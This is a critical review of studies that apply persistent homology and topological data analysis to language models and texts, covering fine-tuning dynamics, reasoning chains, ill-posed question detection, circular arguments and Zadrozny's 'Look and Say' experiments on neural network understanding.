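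Gardinazzi and colleagues ran the corresponding control for loops, with a less expected result. Shuffling the words within film-review sentences raised the middle-layer peak in births of long-lasting loops in Llama 3 and lowered inter-layer persistence in the second half of the model. Nonsense therefore affects the loops, but the middle-layer peak can't be a sign of coherent meaning if nonsense makes it higher. Gardinazzi and colleagues don't explain this result.

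Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, compared kinds of network as well as kinds of text. They treated the token vectors of each sentence as a cloud and summarised its holes in one number, the perforation:

φ = H₁ log 2 + H₂ log 3 + H₃ log 5 + …

The formula for φ multiplies the number of loops (H₁) by log 2, the number of enclosed voids (H₂) by log 3, and so on through the prime numbers, then adds the results. A sentence with three loops and one void has φ = 3 log 2 + log 3, or about 3.18. Since e^φ is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24, and 24 has only one factorisation into primes, we can recover the counts from φ. But the formula gives a short-lived loop the same weight as a long-lasting one.

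Their first models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. They trained these on English, German and Japanese and sampled 2,000 sentences after each pass through the data. Over training, the perforation of the memory states rose from near zero to the mid-teens, while that of the input embeddings fell from the mid-teens to near zero. If a sentence has only loops, a perforation of 15 corresponds to about 22 loops.

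When Fitz and colleagues trained LSTMs on random words instead, the perforation of the memory states stayed at about 2 or below, even when the words had natural frequencies. Sentence lengths were the same as in the natural text, so length can't explain the difference. They suggest that perforation could serve as a detector of natural language. But remembering earlier words doesn't help a network predict random ones, so the memory states of a network trained on random words may just vary less. Comparing the variance or dimension of the two sets of states would show whether counting holes adds anything.

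Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, behaved differently from the LSTMs. In all six layers of the smallest Pythia model, perforation dropped early in training and stayed below 2. In a larger Pythia model, it also vanished on random text. The Pythia models learned from natural text and received random words only as input, so this experiment differs from the one with the LSTMs. A convolutional network had perforation values of 3 to 6 in its middle layers.

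Fitz and colleagues attribute the lack of holes in transformers to their full connections between positions. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the three model types also differ in size and training, and the transformers learned from a different text collection. It also covers only tokens within one sentence. Gardinazzi and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour graph across thousands of prompts and found huge numbers of loops in transformers.

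### Changes during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models, TinyLlama, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B, to be helpful, harmless or both. Their 750 test prompts fall into three conditions, and each condition gives a cloud of 250 points at each of five evenly spaced layers. They averaged the topological statistics over 64 overlapping samples of 160 points from each cloud. Treating these samples as independent would have made tiny differences look highly significant.

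To measure the speed of change, they computed the Wasserstein distance between the loop diagrams of successive checkpoints, five training steps apart. In all four models the speed rose to an early peak and then fell. The peak came within the first 20 steps in Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral. They also recomputed the speeds with the checkpoints in random order. The early concentration of change was significantly stronger in the true order in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal.

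Three simpler measures rise and fall with the same early burst: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points. The loop distance stays raised for longer, at least in Gemma and Phi-3, and Malhotra and colleagues conclude that topology tracks changes the simpler measures miss.

The longer tail could also be noise. A random Gaussian cloud of the same size has about 238 loops. The Wasserstein distance adds up small changes in the bars for all these loops, and these changes can't cancel, whereas small random movements of points largely cancel in the cloud's centre. Computing the distance between two samples from the same checkpoint would show how large the noise is. Another of their statistics, the entropy of the H0 bar lengths, measures how equal the bars are and has little room to vary. With 160 points there are 159 finite bars, so its maximum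 is log 159, about 5.07. The Gaussian cloud reaches this value, and the fine-tuned models come close.

The match with behaviour depends on how finely one measures it. In the three models without earlier instruction training, the rate of refusing harmful requests stayed at about 2 to 3 percent, or one or two of the 60 test prompts, so small changes would not show. In Phi-3, which already had instruction training, refusals rose to between 8 and 40 percent, depending on the training goal.

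A finer measure of behavioural change compares the models' next-token probabilities at successive checkpoints. The topological change peaked five steps before this behavioural change in five of nine runs and at the same time in the other four. Five steps is the smallest difference detectable from the checkpoints. A near match is also expected, because the model computes its output from its hidden states.

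The claim that different training goals leave different topological traces has less support. With three runs per goal, Malhotra and colleagues found no significant difference during the early burst in any of the three models they tested. The differences at the end of training come from one run per goal, which is too few for their permutation test. Malhotra and colleagues also didn't alter the topology to see whether the models' behaviour changed.

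### Counting loops in written reasoning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, applied persistent homology to the reasoning that models write out. Each written step becomes one point, so the point cloud represents the text, not the model's hidden states during reasoning. They compared prompting for a chain of steps, a tree that explores several branches, and a graph whose branches can rejoin. The table gives accuracy and the average number of loops on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and exam questions (MMLU).

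| Method | GSM8K | Loops | MATH | Loops | MMLU | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.0% | 0.08 | 47.5% | 0.12 | 52.9% | 0.04 |
| Tree | 75.5% | 0.27 | 61.7% | 0.25 | 54.1% | 0.28 |
| Graph | 79.0% | 0.70 | 65.7% | 0.56 | 57.9% | 0.93 |

Li and colleagues conclude that richer topology goes with higher accuracy. But before measuring the topology, they modify each step's vector with a code for its position. For a chain, the code gives the step's place in the order; for a tree, it gives the step's depth and branch; and for a graph, it is based on the graph's connections. These codes may therefore account for some of the difference in shape between the methods. Repeating the analysis on the unmodified sentence vectors would measure this effect.

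The amount of text matters too, since exploring several branches produces more steps and so more points. Li and colleagues found that accuracy also rises with the number of tokens and the time taken, and they acknowledge that both predict accuracy better than loops do. When they looked only at the final path to the answer, the correlations reversed, and shorter paths with fewer loops were more accurate. The study is entirely correlational, and its results fit the view that a wider search improves accuracy and produces more loops as a by-product.

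### Detecting and steering ill-posed questions

An ill-posed question, such as "What's the capital?" with no country named, has no valid answer or several plausible ones. Jiang, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of Ill-Posed Questions*, try to detect such a question from the cloud of the question's token vectors before the model answers. They first used three H0 statistics from every layer: the average bar length, how evenly the lengths are spread, and the five longest bars' share of the total length. The current version, *TIPS*, adds four statistics about loops and uses a single layer.

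They tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on two collections of questions. AmbigQA pairs ambiguous questions with clear versions, and CLAMBER sorts questions into nine classes, eight of which are kinds of ill-posed question. The main baseline is a probe that uses seven selected coordinates of the hidden state, so that it has as many inputs as there are topological numbers. The table shows the F1 score averaged over classes and models.

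| Method | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| H0 statistics only | 78.6 | 36.5 |
| Loop statistics only | 66.7 | 25.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 39.4 |
| Probe with seven coordinates | 75.5 | 36.6 |
| Best prompting method | 54.1 | 35.8 |

Loops add nothing on AmbigQA and about three points on CLAMBER. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a tool for inspecting classifiers, leaves loops out because class separation depends on how clusters merge, which H0 already describes. H0 contains the same information as the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, so the AmbigQA result doesn't need persistent homology.

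Question length could explain much of the AmbigQA result. A clear version of a question is usually longer because it adds the missing detail, and the share of the five longest bars depends on length. If all bars were equal, that share would be 5/9, or 56 percent, for a question of 10 tokens and 5/13, or 38 percent, for one of 14. The topological scores are also similar across the eight models, from 78.0 to 79.3, while the probe's range from 66.5 to 83.6. We would expect this if the topological numbers mostly reflected the text of the questions and not how each model represents it. On CLAMBER, the only class that every model's classifier identified perfectly is the one whose prompts include examples, which probably makes them longer. None of the baselines uses the number of tokens.

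The probe is also a weak baseline, since it uses only seven of several thousand coordinates, yet it beats the topological method on AmbigQA for three of the eight models. The first version of the work reported that the topological method outperformed classifiers that use one pooled vector per question, with an average accuracy of 78.9 percent against 67.4 percent for the best of them. But pooling can hide a question's length, so this advantage might also come from length.

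Jiang and colleagues also use topology to steer the model's responses. For each new question, they find the training examples with the most similar topological numbers, some with good responses and some with bad ones. They subtract the average hidden state of the bad examples from that of the good ones and add the difference to the model's hidden states. For the question "What is the most common type of type used in printing?", Llama 3.1 8B normally answers Times New Roman, but with the added vector it generates a question about what "type" means.

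On AmbigQA questions that Llama had handled badly, this produced acceptable responses 76 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for steering based on the seven-coordinate probe. For Qwen3.5 9B, the figures were 35 and 3 percent, respectively. GPT-4.1 judged the responses. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points for the topological method on Qwen.

This experiment shows that the added vectors change behaviour, but it doesn't test the topology, which only selects the examples. The rival method also changes just seven coordinates, while the topological method can change all of them, and this alone might explain the gap in results. Choosing the same number of examples at random, or by question length, and then adding the full difference would show whether the topological selection helps. The steered models would also need to be tested on clear questions,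 because a model that always asks for clarification would do well on this test.

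## Whether a circular argument makes a loop in embedding space

A circular argument relies on the claim it is supposed to prove. For example, someone might argue that a book is true because its author is reliable, and that the author is reliable because the book is true. Tymochko, New and colleagues (2020), in *Argumentative Topology*, turned short texts into point clouds and suggested that a circular argument appears there as a loop. Zadrozny (2021), in *A Note on Argumentative Topology*, rebuilt the method and found no clear relationship between loops and circular reasoning.

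### Turning a text into delay vectors

A cloud of static word vectors doesn't record word order, and an argument depends on order. Tymochko and colleagues therefore used a delay embedding, a technique from the study of dynamical systems:

1. Replace each word with its static vector.
2. Take the dot product of each word vector with one fixed random vector. The text becomes a series of single numbers.
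3. Pair each number with the one τ places later. Each pair is a point in the plane. More generally, D numbers spaced τ apart give a point in D dimensions.
4. Compute the H1 persistence diagram of these points, which records their loops.

If step 2 gives 0 for "no", 1 for "pain" and −1 for "gain", the text "no pain no gain no pain no gain" becomes the series 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1. With τ = 1, the first four points are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the rest repeat them. They are the corners of a square with sides of √2 and diagonals of 2, so a loop appears at √2 and lasts until 2. With τ = 2, the only distinct points are (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which lie on a straight line, so there is no loop.

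The slogan repeats itself but isn't a circular argument. Its loop comes from the repetition, which this combination of tools is good at detecting. In *Sliding Windows and Persistence*, Perea and Harer (2013) show that the delay points of a cosine wave trace an ellipse, and that the length of the longest H1 bar can measure how periodic a signal is. They understand periodicity as "repetition of patterns, whatever these may be".

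### Two arguments that differ in two words

Tymochko and colleagues compared three texts using Word2Vec and GloVe vectors. The circular text begins "There is no way they can win because they do not have enough support", and its second sentence gives the same two claims in reverse order. The valid text is identical except that "if" replaces the first "because" and "so" replaces the second. The third text is a string of unrelated sentences. Tymochko and colleagues published persistence diagrams for these texts but no numerical persistence values, so we can't say how much longer a loop persisted in one text than in another.

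The circular and valid texts are almost the same input. Ignoring punctuation, each has 28 words. With D = 2 and τ = 2, each gives 17 distinct delay points, and 13 of these are the same in both. Both series return to their first point near the end, because both texts finish by repeating "there is no way they can win". Any loop that this repetition creates can therefore appear in the valid argument too.

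The other four points depend on the numbers that the random vector gives to "because", "if" and "so". If these numbers are all within 0.1 of one another, no point moves by more than 0.1 between the two texts. By the stability theorem, the bottleneck distance between the two texts' diagrams is at most 0.2, although only one argument is circular. A larger distance would show that the random vector gives at least two of these words numbers more than 0.1 apart, which it could also do in texts that contain no argument.

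### Zadrozny's reconstruction

Zadrozny used GloVe vectors with 50, 100, 200 and 300 coordinates, as well as several random vectors. Most of the diagrams use the original delay of 2 and dimension of 2, but some use a delay of 2 and a dimension of 3, or the reverse. The test texts include two of the originals and several new ones.

| Text | Reasoning | What the diagrams look like |
|---|---|---|
| Original text about winning | Circular | Change with the random vector |
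| Two versions about a rowing crew | Circular | Can look random, depending on vocabulary and vector size |
| Anarchists in a primary election | Valid | Can look random |
| Gold and platinum are rising, so buy all metals | Inductive | Similar to the syllogism's in one setting |
| Animals evolved, so the lion did | Valid syllogism | Similar to the inductive text's in one setting |
| Original unrelated sentences | None | Range from almost no signal to a fairly strong one |

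The changes caused by the random vector are especially damaging because the text, the word vectors and the logic stay the same. If another random vector gives a different pattern, the pattern can't show a property of the argument. The unrelated sentences are also a problem for the original account, under which such text should look chaotic.

Zadrozny's reconstruction isn't an exact replication. It leaves out Word2Vec, and the published code takes the absolute value of every coordinate, a step Zadrozny doesn't list. In the "no pain no gain" example with τ = 1, this would map the four corners to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and erase the loop. The code also drops the last two delay points of every text, which is a problem because the question is whether a text ends where it began. These choices could have changed individual diagrams, and Zadrozny, like Tymochko and colleagues, judges the diagrams by eye.

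Zadrozny still considers a relationship between topology and circularity plausible, and suggests that finding it will take subtler methods and a proper test on many arguments. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. The counterexamples show that a loop in one diagram isn't a reliable sign of circular reasoning, but a handful of texts can't rule out a weaker statistical link.

### Separating logic from repetition

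An argument can become invalid while its delay points stay nearly the same. Zadrozny's syllogism starts with "Every animal is created by evolution", adds "The lion is an animal", and concludes that the lion is created by evolution. Swapping the last two sentences makes the argument invalid, since something created by evolution need not be an animal. With τ = 2 and no punctuation, the valid version has 12 distinct delay points and the invalid one has 10, all of which are among the 12, so the invalid version adds nothing to the cloud that a topological method could detect as an error.

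Loops can also form without repetition. The delay embedding uses word order to create the points, but persistent homology doesn't depend on the order of those points. Points from distant parts of a text can surround a hole by chance, which may be why the unrelated sentences sometimes gave a strong signal.

A controlled test would vary circularity and repetition separately. Each set would contain four texts, such as these:

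| | Repeated wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | The book is true because its author is reliable. Its author is reliable because the book is true. | The book is true because its author is reliable. We can trust the writer because everything in that volume is correct. |
| Not circular | The book is true if its author is reliable. Its author is reliable, so the book is true. | The book is true if its author is reliable. We can trust the writer, so everything in that volume is correct. |

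If circular logic creates loops, the longest-lived loop should last longer in the top row than in the bottom row, even in the column with new wording. If repetition creates them, the longest-lived loop should last longer in the left column in both rows. Researchers would need several hundred such sets, with texts of similar length. They would also need to fix the delay in advance, average over many random vectors, and vary the connecting words so that "because" doesn't always mark the circular version. Randomly swapping the labels "circular" and "not circular" within each set would give the null baseline.

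Zadrozny doubted in 2021 that a dataset of circular and non-circular arguments existed. According to *Flee the Flaw* (2024), LOGIC was released in 2022 with 2,449 fallacious arguments. It supplies part of such a dataset, since circular reasoning is one of its 13 fallacy types. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) gives the definition of circular reasoning as a text whose end returns to its beginning without having proved itself. But LOGIC has no sound arguments for comparison, and the definition doesn't distinguish circularity from repeated wording. Researchers would still have to write the other three texts in each set.

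### Loops as a sign of good writing

Earlier work interpreted loops in text more favourably. Zhu (2013), in *Persistent Homology Tutorial*, starts from the idea that good articles "tie back" to their earlier content. Zhu makes each sentence a point and sets the distance between consecutive sentences to zero, so the text forms a connected chain. A loop appears when a later sentence resembles an earlier one. In the simplest case, k occurrences of a sentence make k − 1 loops. The number can be lower, so the method doesn't merely count repeats, but repetition still closes the loops.

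Zhu compared essays by children aged 9 to 12 with essays by undergraduates. The children's essays averaged 3.0 loops and the undergraduates' averaged 17.6, but the undergraduates wrote more than twice as many sentences. When Zhu shortened the undergraduates' essays, their average fell to 3.9. The remaining difference was statistically significant, but length accounted for most of the original gap.

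Li and colleagues say that the loops they counted in language models' written reasoning represent "logical redundancy or circular reasoning". If every loop were circular reasoning, their most accurate prompting method would also produce circular reasoning most often. They didn't check whether the steps around a loop depended on one another.

### Entailment and contradiction

One text entails another if the second follows from the first. Savle, Zadrozny and Lee (2019), in *Topological Data Analysis for Discourse Semantics?*, used topology to look for entailment between Canadian court cases. For each of 181 cases, a program had to find the paragraphs in an earlier case that entailed the decision. Only 239 of the 8,794 paragraphs did. The researchers gave a classifier word-frequency features and measures of similarity and relevance, then added the births and deaths of topological features to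 these inputs.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Without topology | 28.2% | 58.3% | 37.6% |
| With topology | 30.7% | 72.5% | 43.0% |

This is a larger gain than topology gave for TED talks, but it may come from very few examples. Savle and colleagues set aside 22 cases for evaluation. At the average rate, these would contain about 29 entailing paragraphs. If the table describes these cases, the rise in recall amounts to finding about four more of them. Savle and colleagues also didn't test whether simpler additions, such as the length of each text, would help as much.

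Savle and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the topological features capture. Their reviewers pointed out that entailment has a direction but distance doesn't. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal" but not the reverse, and the distance between the two sentences is the same either way. A classifier can still use topological features that correlate with entailment, but those features don't indicate which text supports the other.

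A much larger study of contradictions, *Topological Analysis of Contradictions in Text* (Wu, Niu and Rahman, 2022), found almost no gain. It used MultiNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs, and added the longest H0 and H1 bars to three kinds of classifier. For the best one, based on BERT, accuracy rose from 85.1 to 85.4 percent on familiar kinds of text and stayed at 85.9 percent on unfamiliar kinds. On the familiar kinds, precision rose from 80.3 to 82.1 percent but recall fell from 72.5 to 71.0 percent, so F1 stayed at about 76 percent. Making the original classifier slightly more cautious about calling a pair contradictory might have had the same effect.

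Wu and colleagues consider topology most useful for subtle contradictions. With topology, BERT's accuracy on contradictions without obvious signal words rose from 64.4 to 68.2 percent, a gain of five correct answers out of 132. The sample also included ten pairs in which the contradiction comes from switching elements, such as who defeated whom. These pairs are a good test of whether a method detects more than vocabulary. BERT recognised one of the ten without topology and two with it.

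### Loops between words that share a sentence

In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) work directly with a text's words instead of embeddings. They go through the text one sentence at a time, remove very common words, and join all the remaining words in each sentence to one another. Suppose one sentence contains "odd" and "square", the next "square" and "remainder", and the third "odd" and "remainder". The three words now form a loop. If the fourth sentence uses all three together, it fills the loop, which has lasted for one sentence. Unlike a loop among delay vectors, this loop has a readable meaning, which is that each pair of words has appeared in a sentence together but all three have not.

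Their score is the total lifetime of all the loops divided by the average total for shuffled versions of the text. They expected reasoning to score lower, because an argument brings its concepts together. The table gives the median scores for 24 books of each kind and for 135 pairs of mathematics papers.

| Texts | Median score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics books | 0.537 |
| Argumentative philosophy | 0.674 |
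| History | 0.730 |
| Short stories | 0.872 |
| Mathematics papers by people | 0.583 |
| Mathematics papers by OpenAI's models | 0.722 |

The order of the four kinds of book fits the prediction, and the shuffled baseline makes this better evidence than a raw count of loops would be. But the papers by OpenAI's models, which come from a collection of solutions to open problems, score about the same as history books. The reasoning in these papers is mathematical, so the score must also depend on something else, such as writing style. Kapulkin and Kershaw acknowledge that genre, vocabulary and editing may contribute. They also found that the written reasoning of more capable models tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between capability and score across 48 models.

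Their method doesn't detect circular arguments either. Both sentences of the original circular text about winning contain exactly the same words. The first sentence connects all of them and the second adds no new connections, so the text has no loop. The valid version also has no loop, because its two sentences share every word except "if" and "so".

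## The "Look and Say" puzzle and the claim that networks do not understand

The "Look and Say" sequence begins 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221. Each term after the first describes the digits of the one before it. The first term is "one 1", which gives 11. The second is "two 1s", which gives 21, and the third is "one 2, one 1", which gives 1211. The term after 111221 is 312211, because 111221 is "three 1s, two 2s, one 1".

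In *Abstraction, Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021, revised 2022), Zadrozny trained neural networks to apply this rule. The better networks were right on more than 98 percent of test items but made mistakes on the first few terms of the sequence, and Zadrozny concluded that the networks don't understand the puzzle. The study uses neither GloVe nor persistent homology, although Uchendu and Le list it under both. The networks take digits as input, and topology appears only in a hypothesis about why they fail.

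### Training on strings of up to 15 digits

The puzzle requires grouping and counting but no knowledge of the world, so a failure can't be blamed on missing common sense. The rule also works on any string of digits (446988 becomes 24161928), which makes training data easy to generate.

Zadrozny treated the task as translation from a string to its description. The data came from all 14,348,907 strings of 15 digits made of 1s, 2s and 3s, with every run of four or more equal digits cut to three. Real terms of the sequence never have runs longer than three, because four equal digits in a row would contain two neighbouring descriptions of the same digit, such as "two 2s, two 2s", which the rule would have merged.

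Zadrozny trained the networks on two million pairs of strings and descriptions. The first network was an LSTM with only 35,653 adjustable weights. The later ones added an attention mechanism and made between 33 and 158 errors on 10,000 test items. Zadrozny calls these transformers, but the Google tutorial that supplied the code builds a recurrent network with an attention layer. Zadrozny also tried a simpler, reversed puzzle, turning a description back into the string it describes. The networks made 10 to 20 errors in 20,000 items on this puzzle.

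Memorisation can't explain these results. The training pairs cover at most a fifth of the distinct strings in the file, so the networks must have learned something that works on new strings.

### What went wrong on the real sequence

The table shows what the LSTM and two of the attention networks produced for the opening terms.

| Input | Right answer | LSTM | Attention network A | Attention network B |
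|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12311312131113222321 | 11 | 1122 |
| 11 | 21 | 1122311311231112131211 | 112211 | 2132 |
| 21 | 1211 | 121321331112131112111312 | 1211 | 12112332 |
| 1211 | 111221 | 112211123122212213 | 111221 | 111221 |
| 111221 | 312211 | 111212111312331113231 | 312211 | 312211 |

The first four inputs can't have been in the training data if Zadrozny prepared the file as described. Every string in the file either has 15 digits or contains a run of three identical digits that was shortened from a longer run. Fewer than 1 percent of the strings have ten or fewer digits.

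The LSTM's answers are about as long as a typical answer in training. A random string of 15 digits has about 10.3 runs on average (1 + 14 × 2/3), so its description has about 21 digits. For the first six terms, the LSTM wrote between 18 and 24 digits, although the right answers have between 2 and 8. It was also less accurate than its reported loss of 1.5 percent suggests. If this is the usual average cross-entropy per digit, the right digit had a probability of about 98.5 percent, and the chance of getting all 21 digits right was about 73 percent.

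Network B's three wrong answers all begin with the right one and then continue for too long. Network A has the opposite problem on later terms:

| Digits in the input | Digits in the right answer | Digits written | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 8 | Skipped three runs in the middle |
| 14 | 20 | 12 | Stopped after six runs |
| 20 | 26 | 16 | Skipped five runs in the middle |
| 26 | 34 | 18 | Stopped after nine runs |

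In these four answers, each pair of digits from network A accurately describes a run in the input, and the pairs are in the right order. The network grouped and counted the digits correctly but lost track of its position in the input. Two of the inputs are longer than any in training, so those errors show poor generalisation to new lengths. The inputs of 10 and 14 digits are within the training range, and the network should have handled them.

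Zadrozny's argument assumes that a system that had the rule would not make such errors. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) similarly holds that a network that has learned a rule should apply it correctly every time, at least on artificial data without noise. This is reasonable for a program in which the rule alone determines the output, but a trained network can combine a good procedure for describing runs with a bad one for determining where to go next or when to stop. Its errors show that it hasn't learned the whole rule, though it may still have learned part of it.

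The training data also fit more than one rule. Belcak, Schenker and colleagues (2022), in *FACT*, a collection of tests on integer sequences, point out that 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 could continue with 8, as in the Fibonacci sequence, or with 9, as in the number of alkanes with a given number of carbon atoms. Similarly, many rules agree with "Look and Say" on strings of 11 to 15 digits but differ from it on a single digit. People who see the puzzle prefer the simplest rule. Zadrozny reports from experience that most people find it after about half a dozen examples, but did not test people on thousands of strings or on terms with 26 digits, where they would probably make mistakes too.

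### Competence and comprehension

Zadrozny describes the networks as having competence without comprehension. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Zadrozny quotes from the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021). In Dennett's account, animals are good at tasks whose purpose they don't comprehend, while people can understand what they are doing and why.

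Error rates are a poor way to tell competence from comprehension. Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, credits Alan Turing with the insight that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is. A pocket calculator gets every sum right without comprehending arithmetic, and a tired accountant who does comprehend it still makes mistakes. The networks' mistakes on 1 and 11 are therefore gaps in competence. Zadrozny may well be right that these networks comprehend nothing, but we would have no better reason to credit an error-free network of the same kind with comprehension.

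In an interview with Big Think, Dennett also calls comprehension an effect of having many competences, not a separate faculty that produces them. On this view, a system that could apply the rule to strings of any length, explain it, reverse it and adapt it to letters would be closer to comprehending it. Zadrozny trained separate networks for the original and reversed puzzles, so the experiments don't show whether one system could combine even two of these abilities.

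### The continuity hypothesis

Zadrozny suggests that the networks fail because the puzzle has no natural continuous version. Neural networks can provably approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, where continuous means that small enough changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. "Look and Say" is defined only on strings of digits, with nothing between 11 and 12. We could treat the strings as points on a line and draw a curve through the right answers, but infinitely many curves pass through those points, so none is the natural choice. Zadrozny thinks the same explanation may apply to adding integers and to parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

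Topology can define continuity without distances. It declares certain sets of points "open", and a function is continuous if the inputs leading to any open set of outputs also form an open set. Zadrozny hopes that this could help networks to learn functions on discrete data. But whether a given function is continuous depends on which sets we call open. If we call every set of strings open, every function on strings is continuous, including "Look and Say" and parity. Zadrozny notes that the number of possible topologies grows exponentially with the number of points, and doesn't propose one for the puzzle.

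The hypothesis has two other problems. Zadrozny argues that gradient-based training has no canonical form on such data, but training computes gradients with respect to the network's weights, which are continuous even when the inputs are digits. The lack of a unique curve is also common to all functions on discrete data, including those that networks learn well, so it can't explain why the same network succeeds on most strings of 15 digits and fails on 11.

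Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, compared parity with majority, the question of whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Both are functions on the same strings, and neither has a unique continuous version. As strings got longer, transformers' solutions for parity became steeper, meaning that small changes to the weights did more damage, while their solutions for majority did not change significantly. Hahn and Rofin attribute the difference to sensitivity, because flipping any one digit always changes the parity but rarely changes the majority. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes low sensitivity as the discrete counterpart of smoothness, which keeps part of Zadrozny's intuition in a form that researchers can measure.

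Sensitivity also depends on how the network answers. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), some transformers can in principle compute parity but struggle to learn it on long strings. Writing out intermediate steps makes the solutions much less steep. The network can then update the parity one digit at a time, and each step depends on only two values.

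None of this work tests Zadrozny's hypothesis directly. The closest result is from Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), whose *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* proves that, for a broad class of transformers, changing a small enough share of the tokens in a prompt, but not the last one, can change the output probabilities only slightly. A model in this class that confidently predicts 0 after any long row of zeros therefore cannot also learn the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ..., in which the gaps between the 1s keep growing. As the sequence gets longer, the share of 1s shrinks towards zero and the prompt becomes more like a row of zeros, so the model must eventually predict 0 even where the next digit is 1.

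Pasten and colleagues then looked for the effect in real language models:

- They changed one digit in a row of 190 zeros, and every model still predicted 0 next. This is weak evidence, since 0 is a sensible guess after 189 zeros and a single 1.
- They changed one token in each of 100 short Python functions to create a syntax error, and asked whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B gave a different answer for the faulty version in only 21 percent of cases, and phi-4 never did. Poor knowledge of Python could also explain this, and larger models in the Gemma 3 family noticed more errors than smaller ones.
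- They asked models to continue repeating patterns such as 0001 0001. Llama 2 7B succeeded up to a certain pattern length and failed beyond it. It could handle longer patterns when the prompt contained more repetitions.

The theorem describes a limit imposed by the model's continuity, whereas Zadrozny's hypothesis concerns a property that the task lacks. The theorem applies to long inputs in which a tiny share of the tokens changes. In a string of 15 digits, one digit is already 7 percent of the input, so the theorem is unlikely to explain the errors on the puzzle. This limit may not apply when a model writes out more reasoning for longer inputs, a case that Pasten and colleagues leave open.

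Trained models do in effect choose one of the many possible continuous versions of their task. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) fed language models points between word embeddings, which correspond to no word, and found that the models treated them as meaningful. A continuous version can also help under some conditions. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves that transformers can approximate certain functions at every input length if each function's discrete versions approach a single continuous one. The proof covers inputs that vary smoothly, not arbitrary sequences of tokens, and it doesn't rule out learning functions that lack this property.

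### Larger and newer models

Zadrozny's networks were small and were trained from scratch on only this puzzle. Llama 2 7B has about 200,000 times as many weights as the LSTM and was pretrained on a huge amount of text. The errors in the tables therefore can't support a general claim about what neural networks understand.

In tests by Belcak and colleagues, small networks also did poorly at finding rules. The best transformer's prediction for the next number was typically off by a factor of about 1.5 for artificial sequences and 1.8 for sequences from an encyclopedia of mathematics. A baseline that ignores the sequence was off by a factor of about 2.4 or 2.5.

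*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) assesses current models more favourably. It credits them with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains", citing systematic generalisation, learning from examples in a prompt, and multi-step reasoning. Learning from examples in a prompt is close to what people do when they first see the puzzle, and Zadrozny's networks had no opportunity to do it. The paper says that such abilities do not imply humanlike experience, and recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform.

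### Definitions of understanding and evidence from inside the model

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by behaviour alone. A system understands a subject if its average score on questions about it is high enough (for example, 0.7 out of 1) and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer (for example, less than once in 1,000 questions). A subject is any chosen set of questions, along with how often each one comes up.

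This definition leads to different conclusions about Zadrozny's results depending on the set of questions. The table counts every wrong answer as ridiculous, which is stricter than necessary.

| Questions | Share correct | Errors per 1,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 98.4–99.7% | 3.3–15.8 | Too many errors |
| Random strings, reversed puzzle | 99.9% or more | 0.5–1 | At or below the limit |
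| First 11 terms, network A | 55% | 455 | Fails both conditions |

Leyton-Brown and Shoham hold that looking inside a system adds nothing useful to what its answers show. *Large Language Models* (2023) takes a related view, based partly on Dennett's work, that people attribute understanding to others because of how they behave. Potts and colleagues, whom Leyton-Brown and Shoham name as opponents, argued in 2021 that behavioural tests are fallible and that developers can tune systems to pass them.

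The philosopher Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", which looks up every response in an enormous table, illustrates the objection. We could build such a table for this puzzle. With 14,348,907 entries, it would answer every test item correctly but have no answer for a string of 16 digits. Leyton-Brown and Shoham can reply that natural subjects are never so small, and that the questions should include longer strings. But no test can include every length, whereas anyone who saw that the system was a table would know immediately that it would fail at 16 digits.

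In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend the use of such internal evidence. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: having a concept that unites different descriptions of a thing, keeping track of facts about the world, and having a principle that unites many facts. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the contents of each square from the model's hidden states. When they changed a hidden state to flip a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This intervention is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between shapes because it shows that the model uses the representation.

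To illustrate the understanding of principles, Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers disabled parts of the network to separate the general procedure from the memorised answers, which let them follow how each developed.

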